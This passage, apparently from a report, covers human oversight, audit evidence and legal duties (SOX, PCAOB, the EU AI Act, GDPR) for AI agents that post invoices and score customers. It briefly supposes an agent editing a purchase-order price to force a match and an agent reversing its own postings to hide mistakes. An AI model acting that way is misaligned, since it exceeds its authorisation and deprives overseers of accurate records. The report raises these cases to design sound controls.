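Some products limit activity instead of money. Microsoft's Payables Agent processes up to 100 emails a day. The fictional company receives about 500 invoices each working day, so the agent could handle only a fifth of them if each came in its own email. *How do I use AI Agent Studio?* (Mathew, 2025) explains that a builder using Oracle's AI Agent Studio can set the maximum number of times an agent may interact with its tools. This limit can end a run that repeats itself, but a single permitted action could still post a very large invoice.

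### Whether people keep checking

Uniqus Consultech warns that review fatigue and automation bias are risks at every approval gate, and that human reviewers can end up simply agreeing. It gives no data on how often this happens. The studies of overloaded code reviewers (He and colleagues) and of auditors faced with many false alarms (Barr-Pulliam and colleagues) give some support to the concern, but neither tested people who approve an agent's actions.

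Clerks who approve invoices find it hard to stay attentive when errors are rare. If 0.3% of proposals are wrong, a clerk who reviews 500 a day will see one or two errors. As with flags, the approval rate alone can't show whether the clerk is still checking.

The company can measure how many errors clerks catch by adding known ones. For example, it could put 30 altered invoices a month into the queue, marked in a way clerks can't see so that they can never post. If clerks catch 12, the gate stops about 40% of that kind of error, and the company should plan on that figure. It should tell staff that it runs such tests, and it should vary the errors because clerks may learn to recognise a repeated one. Uniqus Consultech recommends a second check in which someone independently repeats a sample of approvals. For significant judgments, it also recommends that reviewers write down what they expect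 before they read the agent's reasons.

Reducing the number of approval requests may help reviewers more than reminding them to concentrate. If the Sales Order Agent prepares 40 orders a day and asks for four confirmations on each, reviewers receive 160 requests a day. The company could stop reviewing ordinary emails from registered customers but continue to review quotes and outgoing messages. However, an attacker who took over a registered customer's mailbox would then face one fewer check.

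When requests are combined, a treasurer may approve 200 payments with one click after looking only at the total. The screen should put unusually large payments, first payments to a payee and payments to recently changed bank accounts at the top, where the treasurer can open them one by one.

### Approving every change or supervising by exception

The argument for having a person approve every change is that nobody knows in advance which postings will be wrong. The agent's most serious mistakes may look correct, as many did in Benchek and colleagues' accounting tests. If the agent also decides which items a person reviews, that person never sees the mistakes it made with high confidence. A person's approval also makes it clear who was responsible for the decision. This approach, which Microsoft took with its Payables Agent, suits a company that has no reliable record of the agent's errors.

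Under supervision by exception, the agent acts alone on routine items and people handle the rest. Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview (preview)* presents the agent as a way to remove bottlenecks in accounts payable. Requiring a two-minute approval for every invoice would preserve much of the bottleneck, and it might add little judgment if clerks accept whatever the agent proposes. A clerk should learn more from six minutes on an invoice with a real problem than from two minutes on one that matches its order.

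The value of approving every posting depends largely on whether reviewers find errors that automatic checks miss, and whether the company can correct the remaining errors before it pays. The fictional company can check the first using its planted errors and the second using the dates on its reversals. Approving every posting adds little protection if staff correct 25 of 27 wrong postings before the payment run, but much more if they usually learn of errors from suppliers after payment.

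Supervision by exception is the better choice for matched invoices from known suppliers, provided the agent doesn't choose all the exceptions. Fixed rules should send some invoices to a person however confident the agent is, and staff should review a random sample of the rest. The case for supervision by exception is much weaker for bank details and payments. A company makes fewer of these decisions, a mistake can cost more, and the company may be unable to reverse it. At two minutes each, checking 30 bank changes a month would take an hour, so staff would have time even for a careful phone call about each one.

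### Stopping an agent

A stop switch prevents further actions but doesn't correct earlier ones, and it may leave work half finished. In Business Central, a user can stop one task or select "Stop all tasks". Microsoft warns that nobody can restart a stopped task and that someone may have to complete the document by hand. An administrator can also disable the Payables Agent for a whole company.

Other ways of halting an agent may not stop all its work. When a company runs out of the credits that pay for Microsoft's Sales Order Agent, the agent stops collecting new emails but still sends replies it has already prepared. According to Microsoft, it resumes automatically when credits return and picks up all the unread emails. If an administrator deactivates the agent and later turns it on again, it also works through emails that arrived in between. An agent reactivated on Friday could therefore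 prepare a quote for a customer who asked for 50 chairs on Monday but bought them elsewhere on Wednesday. Microsoft advises companies to clear old emails before reactivating the agent.

The company should let any employee who works with an agent stop it, but only the agent's owner should restart it. An unnecessary stop causes some delay, while an early restart may repeat the error. The company also needs enough staff to handle the work that piles up during a stop. At 500 invoices a day, a two-day stop leaves 1,000 invoices waiting, and clerks who spend three minutes on each need 50 hours to clear them. Uniqus Consultech recommends a tested fallback that includes up-to-date manual procedures. A drill in a test system could stop the agent halfway through a batch of ten invoices and show which ones it had posted, which it had only matched and which it would process again after a restart.

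### Reversing entries, and what nobody can take back

Suppose a courier bills the fictional company without purchase orders, so three-way matching can't check the amounts. The courier changes its invoice layout, and the agent reads $450.00 as $4,500. Every wrong amount is below the $5,000 limit. The company hasn't yet introduced its cumulative limit, which would have stopped the third invoice. By the time an accountant notices, the agent has posted 40 of these invoices and the company has paid ten. The staff respond in this order:

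1. They hold the 30 unpaid invoices, because a payment would be the hardest thing to reverse.
2. They stop the agent.
3. They use the log to list every entry that the agent made from the new layout.
4. They reverse the wrong entries and post the correct amounts.
5. They ask the courier to return the overpayment.

A reversing entry cancels an earlier entry by recording equal and opposite amounts. For each invoice, it takes $4,500 off both courier costs and the debt to the courier. Another entry then records the correct $450. The original entry stays in the ledger, so an auditor can follow what happened. If the company has already closed the month, the correction may fall in the next one, leaving the earlier month's costs too high unless the company reopens that month.

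How fully staff can repair an error depends on the log. Uniqus Consultech wants each record to include the version of the model, instructions and data that produced it, so that a company can find every record affected by a faulty version. Without that information, staff might correct the 40 courier invoices but miss invoices from another supplier with the same layout. An employee should approve the reversals, because an agent that can reverse its own postings without approval could hide its mistakes or reverse the same invoice twice.

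Restoring an earlier version of the software is separate from correcting the work it has already done. In COSO's case about scanned contracts, a vendor's update made text recognition worse, and the legal team went back to the earlier version within 24 hours. That protects later contracts, but somebody still has to recheck the ones processed with the update.

Reversing entries make the ledger show that the courier owes the company the $40,500 it overpaid on the ten settled invoices, but they don't recover the money. An honest courier can refund it or deduct it from later bills. If changed bank details send a payment to a fraudster, the company's bank may be unable to recover it.

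A sent message also cannot be taken back. If an agent emails a customer a quote for chairs at $12 instead of $120, a second email can correct the price, but the customer may already have accepted the offer. If the first email contained another customer's prices, a correction cannot undo the disclosure. When an agent writes to many customers, a ten-minute delay before sending lets staff cancel a faulty batch, but only if they are alerted to the problem.

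## What auditors and the law require of each class

Reversing the 40 wrong courier invoices corrects the fictional company's ledger, but its auditor will still ask why the controls didn't stop them. US securities law, which aims to keep accounts reliable, matters most for features that post, match or check transactions. EU law on AI and personal data protects people, so it matters most for features that rank job applicants or score a private customer's credit.

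### What management signs for

If the fictional company's shares trade in the United States, Section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires its chief executive and chief financial officer to certify every quarterly and annual report. They state that, to their knowledge, the report contains no material misstatement. They also accept responsibility for the company's controls, confirm that they have evaluated them, and tell the auditor and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses. Section 404 requires management to assess internal control over financial reporting (ICFR) each year. At larger companies, the outside auditor also gives an opinion on those controls.

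The quarterly report must also disclose changes that materially affect ICFR. If the company starts letting its agent post 6,000 invoices a month in August, the officers have to consider whether that is such a change before they sign the third-quarter report. They can do so only if the accounts payable manager has told them.

Since 1977, the Securities Exchange Act has required a public company's controls to give reasonable assurance that transactions and access to assets follow management's "general or specific authorization". The company must also record transactions well enough to prepare its accounts, and compare its records with its actual assets at reasonable intervals.

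In accounting, a specific authorization covers one transaction, such as a treasurer's release of a $6,100 payment. A general authorization covers every transaction that meets set conditions. The rule therefore doesn't require a person to approve each invoice an agent posts. Management can authorize the agent to post any matched invoice of up to $5,000 from a known supplier. A matched $4,800 invoice from such a supplier is then authorized, although no employee has seen it. If the agent raises the price on a purchase order to force a match, the posting falls outside the authorization, even if the ledger balances.

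It therefore matters who set the conditions. If a systems analyst writes "post invoices up to $20,000" into the agent's instructions and no manager approves it, the company will struggle to show that management authorized the larger postings. Lowering the confidence threshold from 0.95 to 0.93 also extends the authorization, to another 500 invoices a month in the earlier example, so the controller who approves that change is approving a class of transactions as well as a software setting.

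### When a company relies on the AI

For internal control over financial reporting (ICFR), auditors need to know whether management relies on the AI, which COSO defines as depending on its output as part of the evidence for a control's design or operating effectiveness. In COSO's two journal-matching examples, management relies on the AI if management approves postings based only on its output, but not if the control owner repeats the matching on all items or a sample and documents the review.

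A company can use a copilot every day without relying on it in this sense. For example, the clerk's email about the chair price is not evidence for any financial reporting control. But if the company counts its monthly variance review as a key control, a controller who signs the review after reading only the copilot's commentary is relying on the copilot. The controller can avoid that reliance by tracing each stated cause to the ledger.

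A company can easily overlook how much it relies on a decision-assist system. Suppose clerks at the fictional company check all 239 flagged invoices against the original documents. They have repeated the system's work on those, but the company still depends on the system for the 9,761 it didn't flag. If the company presents the detector as its control against duplicate payments, it is treating the lack of a flag as evidence that an invoice isn't a duplicate. Checking a sample of the unflagged invoices would provide some independent evidence.

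An agent that posts invoices carries out transactions, which is not in itself a control. The company begins to rely on the agent when it uses the agent's output to show that the postings are right, for example by skipping a clerk's review because the agent's confidence is 0.95. If an accountant instead checks the furniture account each month against orders and delivery records, without using the agent's output, that check is the control. If the check is precise enough to find a material error, the company might not need to rely on the agent for that account.

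COSO's boundary between reliance and non-reliance is loose. A control owner who repeats 25 of 10,000 matches fits the wording of COSO's non-reliance example, but management still depends on the AI for most of the other 9,975. COSO calls this a working definition. KPMG's *COSO releases GenAI roadmap* (2026) describes reliance as an emerging topic and stresses that the guidance is neither a formal control framework nor an update to the 2013 framework. A small sample may therefore not satisfy a company's auditor. Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* (2026) advises management to agree early with internal and external auditors on what evidence will be sufficient.

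### The evidence to keep

When a company relies on AI, COSO expects the same standard of evidence as for any other ICFR control. The company should document the prompt, configuration and model version, explain how it chose its samples, and show how it resolved exceptions. COSO also describes an AI "bill of materials", a record of the components behind an output, including system messages, parameters and plugins.

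The table applies these expectations to a posting by the fictional company's agent.

| Evidence | Example | What an auditor can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Posting instructions, version 7, approved by the controller in August | Whether management approved what the agent was told to do |
| Configuration | Threshold of 0.95, value limit of $5,000, list of permitted tools | Whether the settings matched the approved policy |
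| Model version | The vendor's version name and the date the company started using it | Which postings to retest after a change |
| Input and output | The supplier's PDF, the order, the chosen account and the entry number | Whether the result was right |
| Reviewer | The clerk's name, the date and the documents opened | Whether an authorised person checked the posting, and against what |
| Exceptions | Failed matches, overrides and how staff resolved each one | Whether the difficult cases received attention |
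| Sampling rationale | Why the company tested these invoices and not others | Whether the sample could have found the likely errors |

The company should start keeping this evidence before the first posting, because the evidence may be impossible to recreate later. In February an auditor may ask why the agent posted an invoice to office supplies the previous March. If the vendor has since withdrawn the model the agent used, the company can't run the invoice through it again. An agent's log supplies much of the record, but it won't show which documents a clerk opened outside the system.

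### Why auditors can test a fixed control once

An ERP system applies the same 2% price tolerance to every invoice. An auditor can test it with one invoice 1.9% above the order price and another 2.1% above. If the system passes the first and stops the second, 1,000 more tests of the same rule would add very little.

Appendix B of PCAOB standard AS 2201 lets the auditor carry forward an earlier test result for a fully automated control, a practice called benchmarking. Fully automated controls qualify because they don't fail through human tiredness or carelessness. The auditor must verify that the control hasn't changed since the last test, called the baseline. The general IT controls must also be effective, and the auditor must keep testing them. If these conditions hold, the auditor can conclude that the automated control still works without repeating the specific tests.

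The auditor also has to consider the data the control relies on. In the standard's example, a program that calculates interest uses a table of rates, so an unchanged program can still give wrong results if someone alters the table. The 2% setting is the equivalent for the price tolerance.

AS 2201 sets no fixed interval for renewing the baseline, but companies generally consider three years appropriate, according to Protiviti (2022). Protiviti adds that high-risk areas such as revenue are typically not eligible. A change in the business can also make the old test inadequate. For example, a control designed for positive amounts may stop working when negative amounts, such as credits, begin to appear in the account.

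Nearly all of these conditions are hard to meet with a language model. It may assign an invoice to furniture today and an identical one to office supplies tomorrow, so one correct result is weak evidence that the next will be correct. Its output may also change because a document it retrieves has changed, even if nobody has touched the model or its instructions. AS 2201 considers benchmarking especially effective for purchased software when program changes are unlikely, for example because the vendor gives customers no access to the source code. A customer can't change a hosted model either, but the vendor can, perhaps without the customer noticing.

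Some AI features vary less. A credit model with fixed weights will normally give the same score to the same data, so it behaves more like an ordinary program than a language model does. An auditor could verify that the weights were unchanged, but would still need to know whether the scores fit this year's customers. The rule that sends invoices scoring 0.80 or higher to a clerk is a fixed control, even when the company retrains the scoring model every month.

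The fictional company can use this distinction when designing its agent. If the ERP system enforces the three-way match, the $5,000 limit and the ban on editing orders, the auditor may be able to benchmark all three. The auditor then needs fresh evidence mainly about the agent's own decisions, such as which ledger account to use. If these controls exist only in the agent's instructions, the auditor has to test whether the agent follows them.

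The auditor's opinion on ICFR applies to a single date, usually the last day of the financial year, but the auditor needs evidence that the controls worked for a sufficient period before that date. If the company replaces its model on 15 December, the new one has only about two weeks of history by 31 December. To rely on the control for the whole year in the financial statement audit, the auditor also needs evidence for the old model.

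AS 2201 requires the auditor to test a control directly, because the absence of errors in the accounts doesn't prove that the control works. An agent that processes invoices, for example, may have made no errors that year only because the invoices were easy.

For systems whose outputs vary, COSO lists other sources of evidence: human review, tests on prepared cases, comparison with other models or fixed algorithms, continuous monitoring, and independent validation. Deloitte says "set-and-forget" doesn't work and suggests monitoring the number and size of transactions and the share that people override. COSO also expects the meaning of "control failure" to change, as companies set tolerances for several measures instead of using a single pass-or-fail test.

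A tolerance doesn't replace the legal test. Under AS 2201, a material weakness exists when there is a reasonable possibility that the controls will fail to prevent or detect a material misstatement in time. Suppose an error of $2 million would be material for the fictional company. Its agent makes 27 wrong postings a month, worth $54,000, or $648,000 a year if nobody corrects them, which is below that threshold. But if nothing limits the size of a posting, a single misread invoice could exceed $2 million. The value limit may therefore matter more to the audit than a small improvement in accuracy.

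Fixing a fault doesn't settle whether it was a control deficiency. KPMG advises companies that change an AI system after finding a problem to consider what the problem implies for internal control over financial reporting. If an analyst rewrites an agent's instructions in October because the agent has been posting repair costs as furniture, the company should also ask which control should have caught those errors and why it didn't.

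### What US regulators said in 2025 and 2026

Officials at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the PCAOB have applied existing duties to AI in financial reporting, mostly in speeches and staff statements, which are not binding. Neither body has written separate rules for it.

In June 2025 Anita Doutt, then the SEC's acting deputy chief accountant for professional practice, named risk assessment and the ability to retrace an algorithm's steps as key safeguards (Bloomberg Law, *SEC Cautions Companies on Risks AI Poses to Financial Reporting*, 2025). That December, SEC staff reminded auditors to understand and document a model's design and stressed human oversight of AI-driven controls (EY, 2025). A customer may find the design hard to document if the vendor keeps it secret, but the customer can more easily retrace a transaction if it has kept the inputs, settings and outputs.

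In June 2026, Michal Dusza, a deputy chief accountant at the SEC, said the staff were not planning detailed rules because the tools vary too much and change too quickly (Ho, 2026, *SEC Staff Eye AI Reminders, Not Prescriptive Rules, for Financial Reporting*). He pointed companies to existing frameworks such as COSO's and raised three concerns: AI inside service providers' systems, the quality of the data that AI uses, and whether management's risk assessment keeps up. In the past, a small group of people could change financial reporting systems. Now companies encourage employees at every level to experiment, so an annual risk assessment may miss tools that employees adopt during the year.

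Dusza also said that the staff might issue reminders in the following months. On 3 December 2026 the SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, published a statement on the subject, subtitled "The Guiding Principles Still Hold" (Newsroom America, *SEC Chief Accountant Kurt Hohl Addresses Responsible Use of Super Intelligence*, 2026). According to National Law Review's *The SEC's 2027 Examination Priorities* (2026), the SEC uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" because of Executive Order 14434, and the legal standards are unchanged.

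*SEC'den yapay zeka uyarısı* (Para, 2026), a Turkish press report on Hohl's statement, says that companies mainly use AI for tasks such as accounting research and document review, though some have begun to use it in the financial close, consolidation and internal control. Hohl warns that "black box" systems carry different risks from traditional IT. Management keeps final responsibility for the financial statements and can't pass it to a technology vendor. *美国SEC警示财报AI风险 管理层责任不得转移技术供应商* (观点新媒体, 2026), a Chinese press report, adds that management likewise can't pass on responsibility for the effectiveness of internal control.

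The PCAOB has moved more slowly. Board member Christina Ho said in November 2025 that it had fallen behind on technology and that audit firms needed clear, principle-based guidance (Bloomberg Law, *US Audit Board Member Urges Agency to Catch Up on AI Advances*, 2025). A year later, the PCAOB's *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities* lists staff guidance on "super intelligence" as planned. The guidance is to cover how a company's use of AI affects its audit and how auditors use AI. The PCAOB's *All Updates and News Releases* (2026) lists no such guidance among its releases from 9 September to 19 November.

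Until it does, auditors have to assess AI under standards written for people and fixed programs. Two audit firms could reasonably ask for different evidence about the same agent, which is another reason for a company to discuss its plans with its own auditor first.

### When the vendor runs the software

Most companies run their ERP system on a vendor's servers, so they can't inspect all the controls themselves. They often obtain a SOC 1 report, in which an independent auditor describes and assesses a service provider's controls that affect its customers' financial reporting. A Type 1 report covers only the design of the controls on a given date. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period. Under AS 2201, a report without such tests provides no evidence that the controls operated effectively.

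A Type 2 report may still not cover the agent. KPMG warns that standard SOC 1 reports may not address all the risks of agents built into ERP systems. A report might show that the vendor restricts access to its servers and approves program changes, but not whether the agent picks the right ledger account. KPMG advises customers to map each risk to a control objective in the report and look for gaps. If the ERP vendor gets its model from another company, the customer may need a report from that supplier too.

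The vendor's controls often work only if the customer performs certain tasks, which SOC 1 reports list as complementary user entity controls. For example, the vendor's software may enforce user permissions, but the customer has to decide who gets them and revoke them when employees leave. KPMG expects customers to depend increasingly on such controls, carried out by people, as vendors build AI into their processes.

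The vendor's report also covers only a set period. Suppose the fictional company's year ends on 31 December, the report covers January to September, and the vendor replaces the agent's model in November. The report can't show how the new model behaves. AS 2201 directs the auditor to do additional work when a significant period has passed since the period the report covers, starting by asking management what has changed. The company could also independently reprocess a selection of the agent's invoices and compare the results, which the standard accepts as a type of evidence.

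SOC 2 reports cover matters such as security, availability and confidentiality. SAP (2026) cites its ISO/IEC 42001 certification, which covers how an organisation manages AI. KPMG considers AI certifications useful for assessing a vendor, but says they generally don't address the process risks relevant to internal control over financial reporting. A buyer can therefore use SAP's certificate to help assess SAP, but should still test the postings.

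### Which uses the EU treats as high-risk

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, regulates AI systems largely by what people use them for. A copilot that evaluates job applicants can be high-risk, while an agent that posts supplier invoices usually isn't. A company therefore has to record what each system is used for as well as its class.

The high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act include employment, a common use of business software. This category covers filtering applications, evaluating candidates, deciding on promotion or dismissal, monitoring workers' performance, and allocating tasks based on workers' behaviour or personal traits. A CRM feature that gives the best sales leads to the employees with the highest past sales may count as allocating tasks based on behaviour, even if the company thinks of it only as a sales tool.

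The other is evaluating the creditworthiness of natural persons, meaning individual people. This covers scoring a private customer but not a furniture chain that wants 30 days' credit. A sole trader is also a natural person. The Act makes an exception for systems used to detect financial fraud, but if a company builds a fraud score and later uses it to refuse people credit, the exception probably doesn't cover the new use.

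| Feature | Likely position under Annex III |
|---|---|
| Matches and posts supplier invoices | Not listed |
| Flags possible payment fraud | Not high-risk as credit scoring |
| Scores a limited company's credit | Not listed |
| Scores a private customer's credit | High-risk |
| Ranks job applicants | High-risk |
| Ranks business sales leads | Usually not listed |

Article 6(3) exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. A system may qualify if it does a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has completed, detects departures from earlier decision patterns without replacing human judgment, or prepares for a person's assessment. Software that converts CVs into one file format might qualify, but software that ranks the applicants would not, because a system that profiles people always remains high-risk. SAP's summary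 of the exemptions leaves out the profiling rule.

SAP assesses its Joule Agents feature by feature. So far, it has confirmed high-risk classifications mainly in SuccessFactors, its human resources software, and it expects to find more. It also warns that a customer's use can bring an otherwise exempt feature within Annex III. Under Article 25 of the Act, a customer that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. A company that uses a general-purpose agent builder to make a recruitment tool could therefore have to prepare technical documentation and complete a conformity assessment, among other duties.

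Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias. SAP says its existing ERP approval steps enforce human oversight where the Act requires it. Those steps can stop an action until someone approves it, but they don't ensure that the approver reviews it carefully.

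Article 26 of the EU AI Act sets duties for deployers, the organisations that use high-risk AI systems. They must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, report serious problems, and ensure that the input data they control is relevant and sufficiently representative. Employers must tell affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. Companies that use AI to score people's credit must also assess its effect on fundamental rights before first use.

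Deployers must keep the system logs they control for at least six months. Six months is too short for many audits. An auditor who examines a January posting the following February needs a record that is 13 months old, so the company should set its retention period to match the longest duty that applies.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that the EU adopted in 2026, moved the start date for the Annex III duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products covered by certain EU safety laws, such as toys and lifts, the date is now 2 August 2028. SAP published its brief on 17 June, before the change took effect, so readers shouldn't assume that the Act's "statutory timeline" mentioned there is the current one. A company buying recruitment software should use the extra time to get the vendor's classification in writing, since it may still be using the product in December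 2027.

### When a score is the decision

The delay doesn't affect the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Such a decision is allowed if it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on explicit consent. When a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result.

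The SCHUFA case limits the argument that a company can avoid Article 22 by having an employee press the final button. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated the probability that a person would repay a loan and supplied the score to banks. A woman whose loan application had failed asked how the agency had reached her score. SCHUFA outlined its method but refused to give the details, calling them trade secrets. It argued that it only provided the score and that the bank made the decision.

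The EU Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the referring court, a low score led the bank to refuse the loan in almost every case. The judges were also concerned that if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the credit agency, which understood the score, would not have to explain it under the rules on automated decisions. The bank would have to, but might not be able to.

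Suppose the fictional company scores private customers who want to pay for furniture over 12 months. If a fixed rule rejects everyone above a 10% risk of default, the decisions are fully automated. If a credit controller receives the same scores and follows 399 out of 400, the decisions may still count as automated, even though a person made each one. The controller's review matters if they look at other information, such as proof of a new job, and have the authority to overrule the score.

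Article 22 doesn't cover every score. Moving a prospective customer from tenth to fortieth on a call list is unlikely to have a significant effect, and the article doesn't protect a limited company that receives a poor credit score. But a company that refuses a person credit should be able to explain the result. In a 2025 case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the same court held that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, so handing over a complex formula isn't enough.

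### Models in banks

Banks have a longer tradition of checking scores. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), two US bank supervisors, issued guidance on model risk, known at the Federal Reserve as SR 11-7. It defines a model as a quantitative method that turns input data into quantitative estimates. This definition clearly covers credit scoring but not a copilot's drafting of emails. An agent may contain a model without being one as a whole.

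The guidance calls for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by informed people who are independent enough to question a model and influential enough to get it changed. These reviewers examine whether the reasoning behind the model is sound, monitor its performance, and compare its predictions with what happened. A bank that buys a model from a vendor still has to validate its own use of it.

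Supervisors have been reconsidering how strictly to apply this approach. In October 2025 the OCC told community banks that it doesn't require them to validate every model annually, and said it was considering broader changes with the other agencies. A bank should confirm which guidance its supervisor currently applies before it bases a control programme on the 2011 text. The furniture company isn't bound by the guidance, but comparing predictions with outcomes would be just as useful for its credit scores.

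### What a chatbot tells a customer

A company may also be held responsible for what its software tells customers. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. It told him he could book at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. But the reply linked to a page that said the airline didn't give the reduction after travel. He bought the tickets, applied and was refused.

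In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation over information its chatbot gave a customer, and awarded about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. The tribunal understood Air Canada to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It rejected this because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and found that customers had no reason to know that one part of the site was more reliable than another.

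The case involved a small claim and the decision doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning is a useful warning because it didn't depend on how the chatbot worked. With a copilot, the user could have opened the linked page and corrected the answer before sending it. The chatbot's answer took effect as soon as Moffatt received it, so the company needed a control before then, such as limiting answers about refunds to approved text. Since a link to the correct policy didn't protect Air Canada, a general notice that AI can make mistakes may not protect another company.

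Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious.

### Duties by class

The table summarizes the duties of a US-listed company with customers and employees in the EU. The bank guidance applies only if the company is a bank.

| Duty | Copilot | Decision-assist system | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorization under US securities law | The person who accepts the draft needs authority for the transaction | Management approves the threshold and any automatic rule | Management approves the types of transaction, limits and exceptions in advance |
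| Reliance for ICFR | Arises if a reviewer uses the draft as evidence without checking it | Often arises for the items the system doesn't flag | Arises if the agent's output or confidence replaces an independent check |
| Main audit evidence | Draft, sources, final version and reviewer | Model version, threshold, test results and resolved flags | Instructions, settings, model version, actions, approvals and exceptions |
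| Carrying forward an earlier test | Possible for access rules, not for the person's review | Possible for fixed routing rules, harder for changing scores | Possible for limits enforced outside the model, not for its judgments |
| Vendor's SOC 1 report | Check coverage if the draft supports a financial control | Check whether it covers the score as well as the software | Check whether it covers the agent, and carry out the customer's own controls |
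| EU AI Act | High-risk if it evaluates job applicants, unless an exemption applies | High-risk for hiring or for scoring people's credit | High-risk if it carries out or materially influences a listed use |
| GDPR Article 22 | Unlikely to apply if the person makes a real decision | Can apply to the score itself if others rely on it heavily | Applies if it makes a significant decision about a person alone |
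| US bank model-risk guidance | Drafted text fits the 2011 definition poorly | Covers credit scores and similar estimates | Covers any quantitative model the agent uses |
| Statements to customers | The employee checks the message before sending it | A score alone makes no statement to a customer | The company needs controls before the message goes out |

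## Moving a process from one class to another

An auditor needs evidence about an agent's own decisions, and a company can collect much of it before it lets the agent commit anything. At the fictional invoice company, clerks begin with a copilot that drafts a ledger entry for each of the 10,000 monthly invoices, and they check every draft. Later, a decision-assist system flags about 1,000 doubtful entries for close review, and the clerks post the rest in batches. Finally, an agent posts most entries. With each move, people stop checking some invoices, so the company has to know how many errors those checks were catching.

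It takes the same four steps before each move. The table describes them for the move to an agent, with invented limits.

| Step | What happens to the AI's output | What the company needs before going on |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | There is none yet | The clerks' own error rate |
| Shadow run | Software records it, and nobody uses it | Enough correct cases from the invoices it plans to release |
| Limited release | The agent posts invoices under $500 from 40 familiar suppliers | A clean random sample and few reversals |
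| Wider release | The agent posts matched invoices of up to $5,000 from known suppliers | The same checks, repeated every month |

### Measuring the clerks first

The company picks 1,000 of last quarter's postings at random. An accountant works out the right entry for each from the supplier's PDF, the order and the delivery record, without seeing what the clerk posted. Eight of the clerks' postings, or 0.8%, are wrong. With a sample of this size, the true rate could be from about 0.35% to 1.6%, so an agent that gets 0.6% wrong might be better or worse than the clerks.

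The accountant also records the type of each error. If seven of the eight were postings to a neighbouring ledger account, each of those takes a few minutes to fix. An agent with the same error rate would do more damage if its errors were postings to the wrong supplier. The exercise takes about 100 hours at six minutes an invoice, but without it the company can compare the agent only with perfection or with the vendor's claims.

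### Recording the AI's answers without using them

In a shadow run, the AI processes the same live invoices as the clerks, but its answers go to a separate file and have no effect. The clerks shouldn't see these answers, because they may simply agree with them. COSO describes a similar step for a tool that extracts clauses from contracts. Each new type of clause goes through a side-by-side pilot before production, and the tool's owner reviews the results.

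Suppose the agent and the clerks agree on 9,850 of the month's 10,000 invoices. A third person settles the other 150 from the documents, without knowing which answer came from the agent. The agent was wrong on 90 of them and the clerks on 65, including five on which both were wrong. An unclear invoice can also mislead both into the same wrong answer, so the company checks 600 of the invoices on which they agreed. It finds no errors, which suggests that fewer than about 50 of the 9,850 are wrong. The agent's error rate is then between 0.9% and 1.4%.

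The agent made 90 known errors on 10,000 invoices, and that rate of 0.9% is probably too high for a general release. But 70 of those errors fall among 1,600 invoices that are large, come from new suppliers or have no matching order. The other 8,400 invoices had 20 known errors, a rate of 0.24%. The company drew this boundary after seeing where the errors were, which makes the lower rate look better than it should, so it should test the same boundary on the next month's invoices.

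A shadow run doesn't test what the agent would do if the ERP system rejected an entry or a confirmation got lost, because the agent never posts. A test copy of the system can cover those cases. Shadow runs also cost money. According to SAPinsider, a publication for SAP customers, SAP's standard rate in mid-2026 was 0.02 "AI Units" for each agent action. If each of the six tool calls for the chair invoice counted as an action, a month's shadow run would use 1,200 units.

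### How many clean cases are enough

Let *p* be the agent's true error rate and *n* the number of invoices that the company checks, drawn at random. The chance of finding no errors is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The company looks for the value of *p* at which a clean sample would be a 5% fluke:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *np* is about 3 and the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3/*n*. The company needs about 600 cases without an error to claim a rate under 0.5%, and about 3,000 to claim a rate under 0.1%.

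If the sample contains one error, the relevant probability is that of finding at most one, which is (1 − *p*)ⁿ + *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹. This falls to 5% when *np* is about 4.74, so supporting the claim that the error rate is under 0.5% now requires about 950 cases. The table extends the calculation.

| Errors found | Cases needed to claim under 0.5% | Cases needed to claim under 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 3,000 |
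| 1 | 950 | 4,750 |
| 2 | 1,260 | 6,300 |
| 3 | 1,550 | 7,750 |

The company should set the sample size before it starts. If it plans for 600 and extends to 950 only when an error turns up, an agent with a true error rate of 0.5% gets a second chance and would pass about 7.5% of the time instead of 5%.

An agent that is good enough can also fail the test. One with a true error rate of 0.3% would get through 600 checks without an error only about one time in six. If the test allowed up to 12 errors in 4,000 checks, the agent would pass slightly more than half the time, but the checks would take 400 hours at six minutes each. A company whose agent is close to its limit may find it cheaper to leave the harder invoices with clerks than to prove that the agent can handle them.

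All of this assumes that the sample resembles the invoices the agent will process. Six hundred clean invoices from one courier are little evidence of how the agent will handle invoices from anyone else. A sample from one ERP system is similarly weak evidence for another, and companies usually have several. In a survey quoted in Forrester's *Agentic ERP Won’t Scale Until CIOs Control The Proof, The Price*, only 7% of ERP decision-makers ran a single instance. If two subsidiaries use different account codes, each needs its own sample.

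### Cases too rare for the main sample

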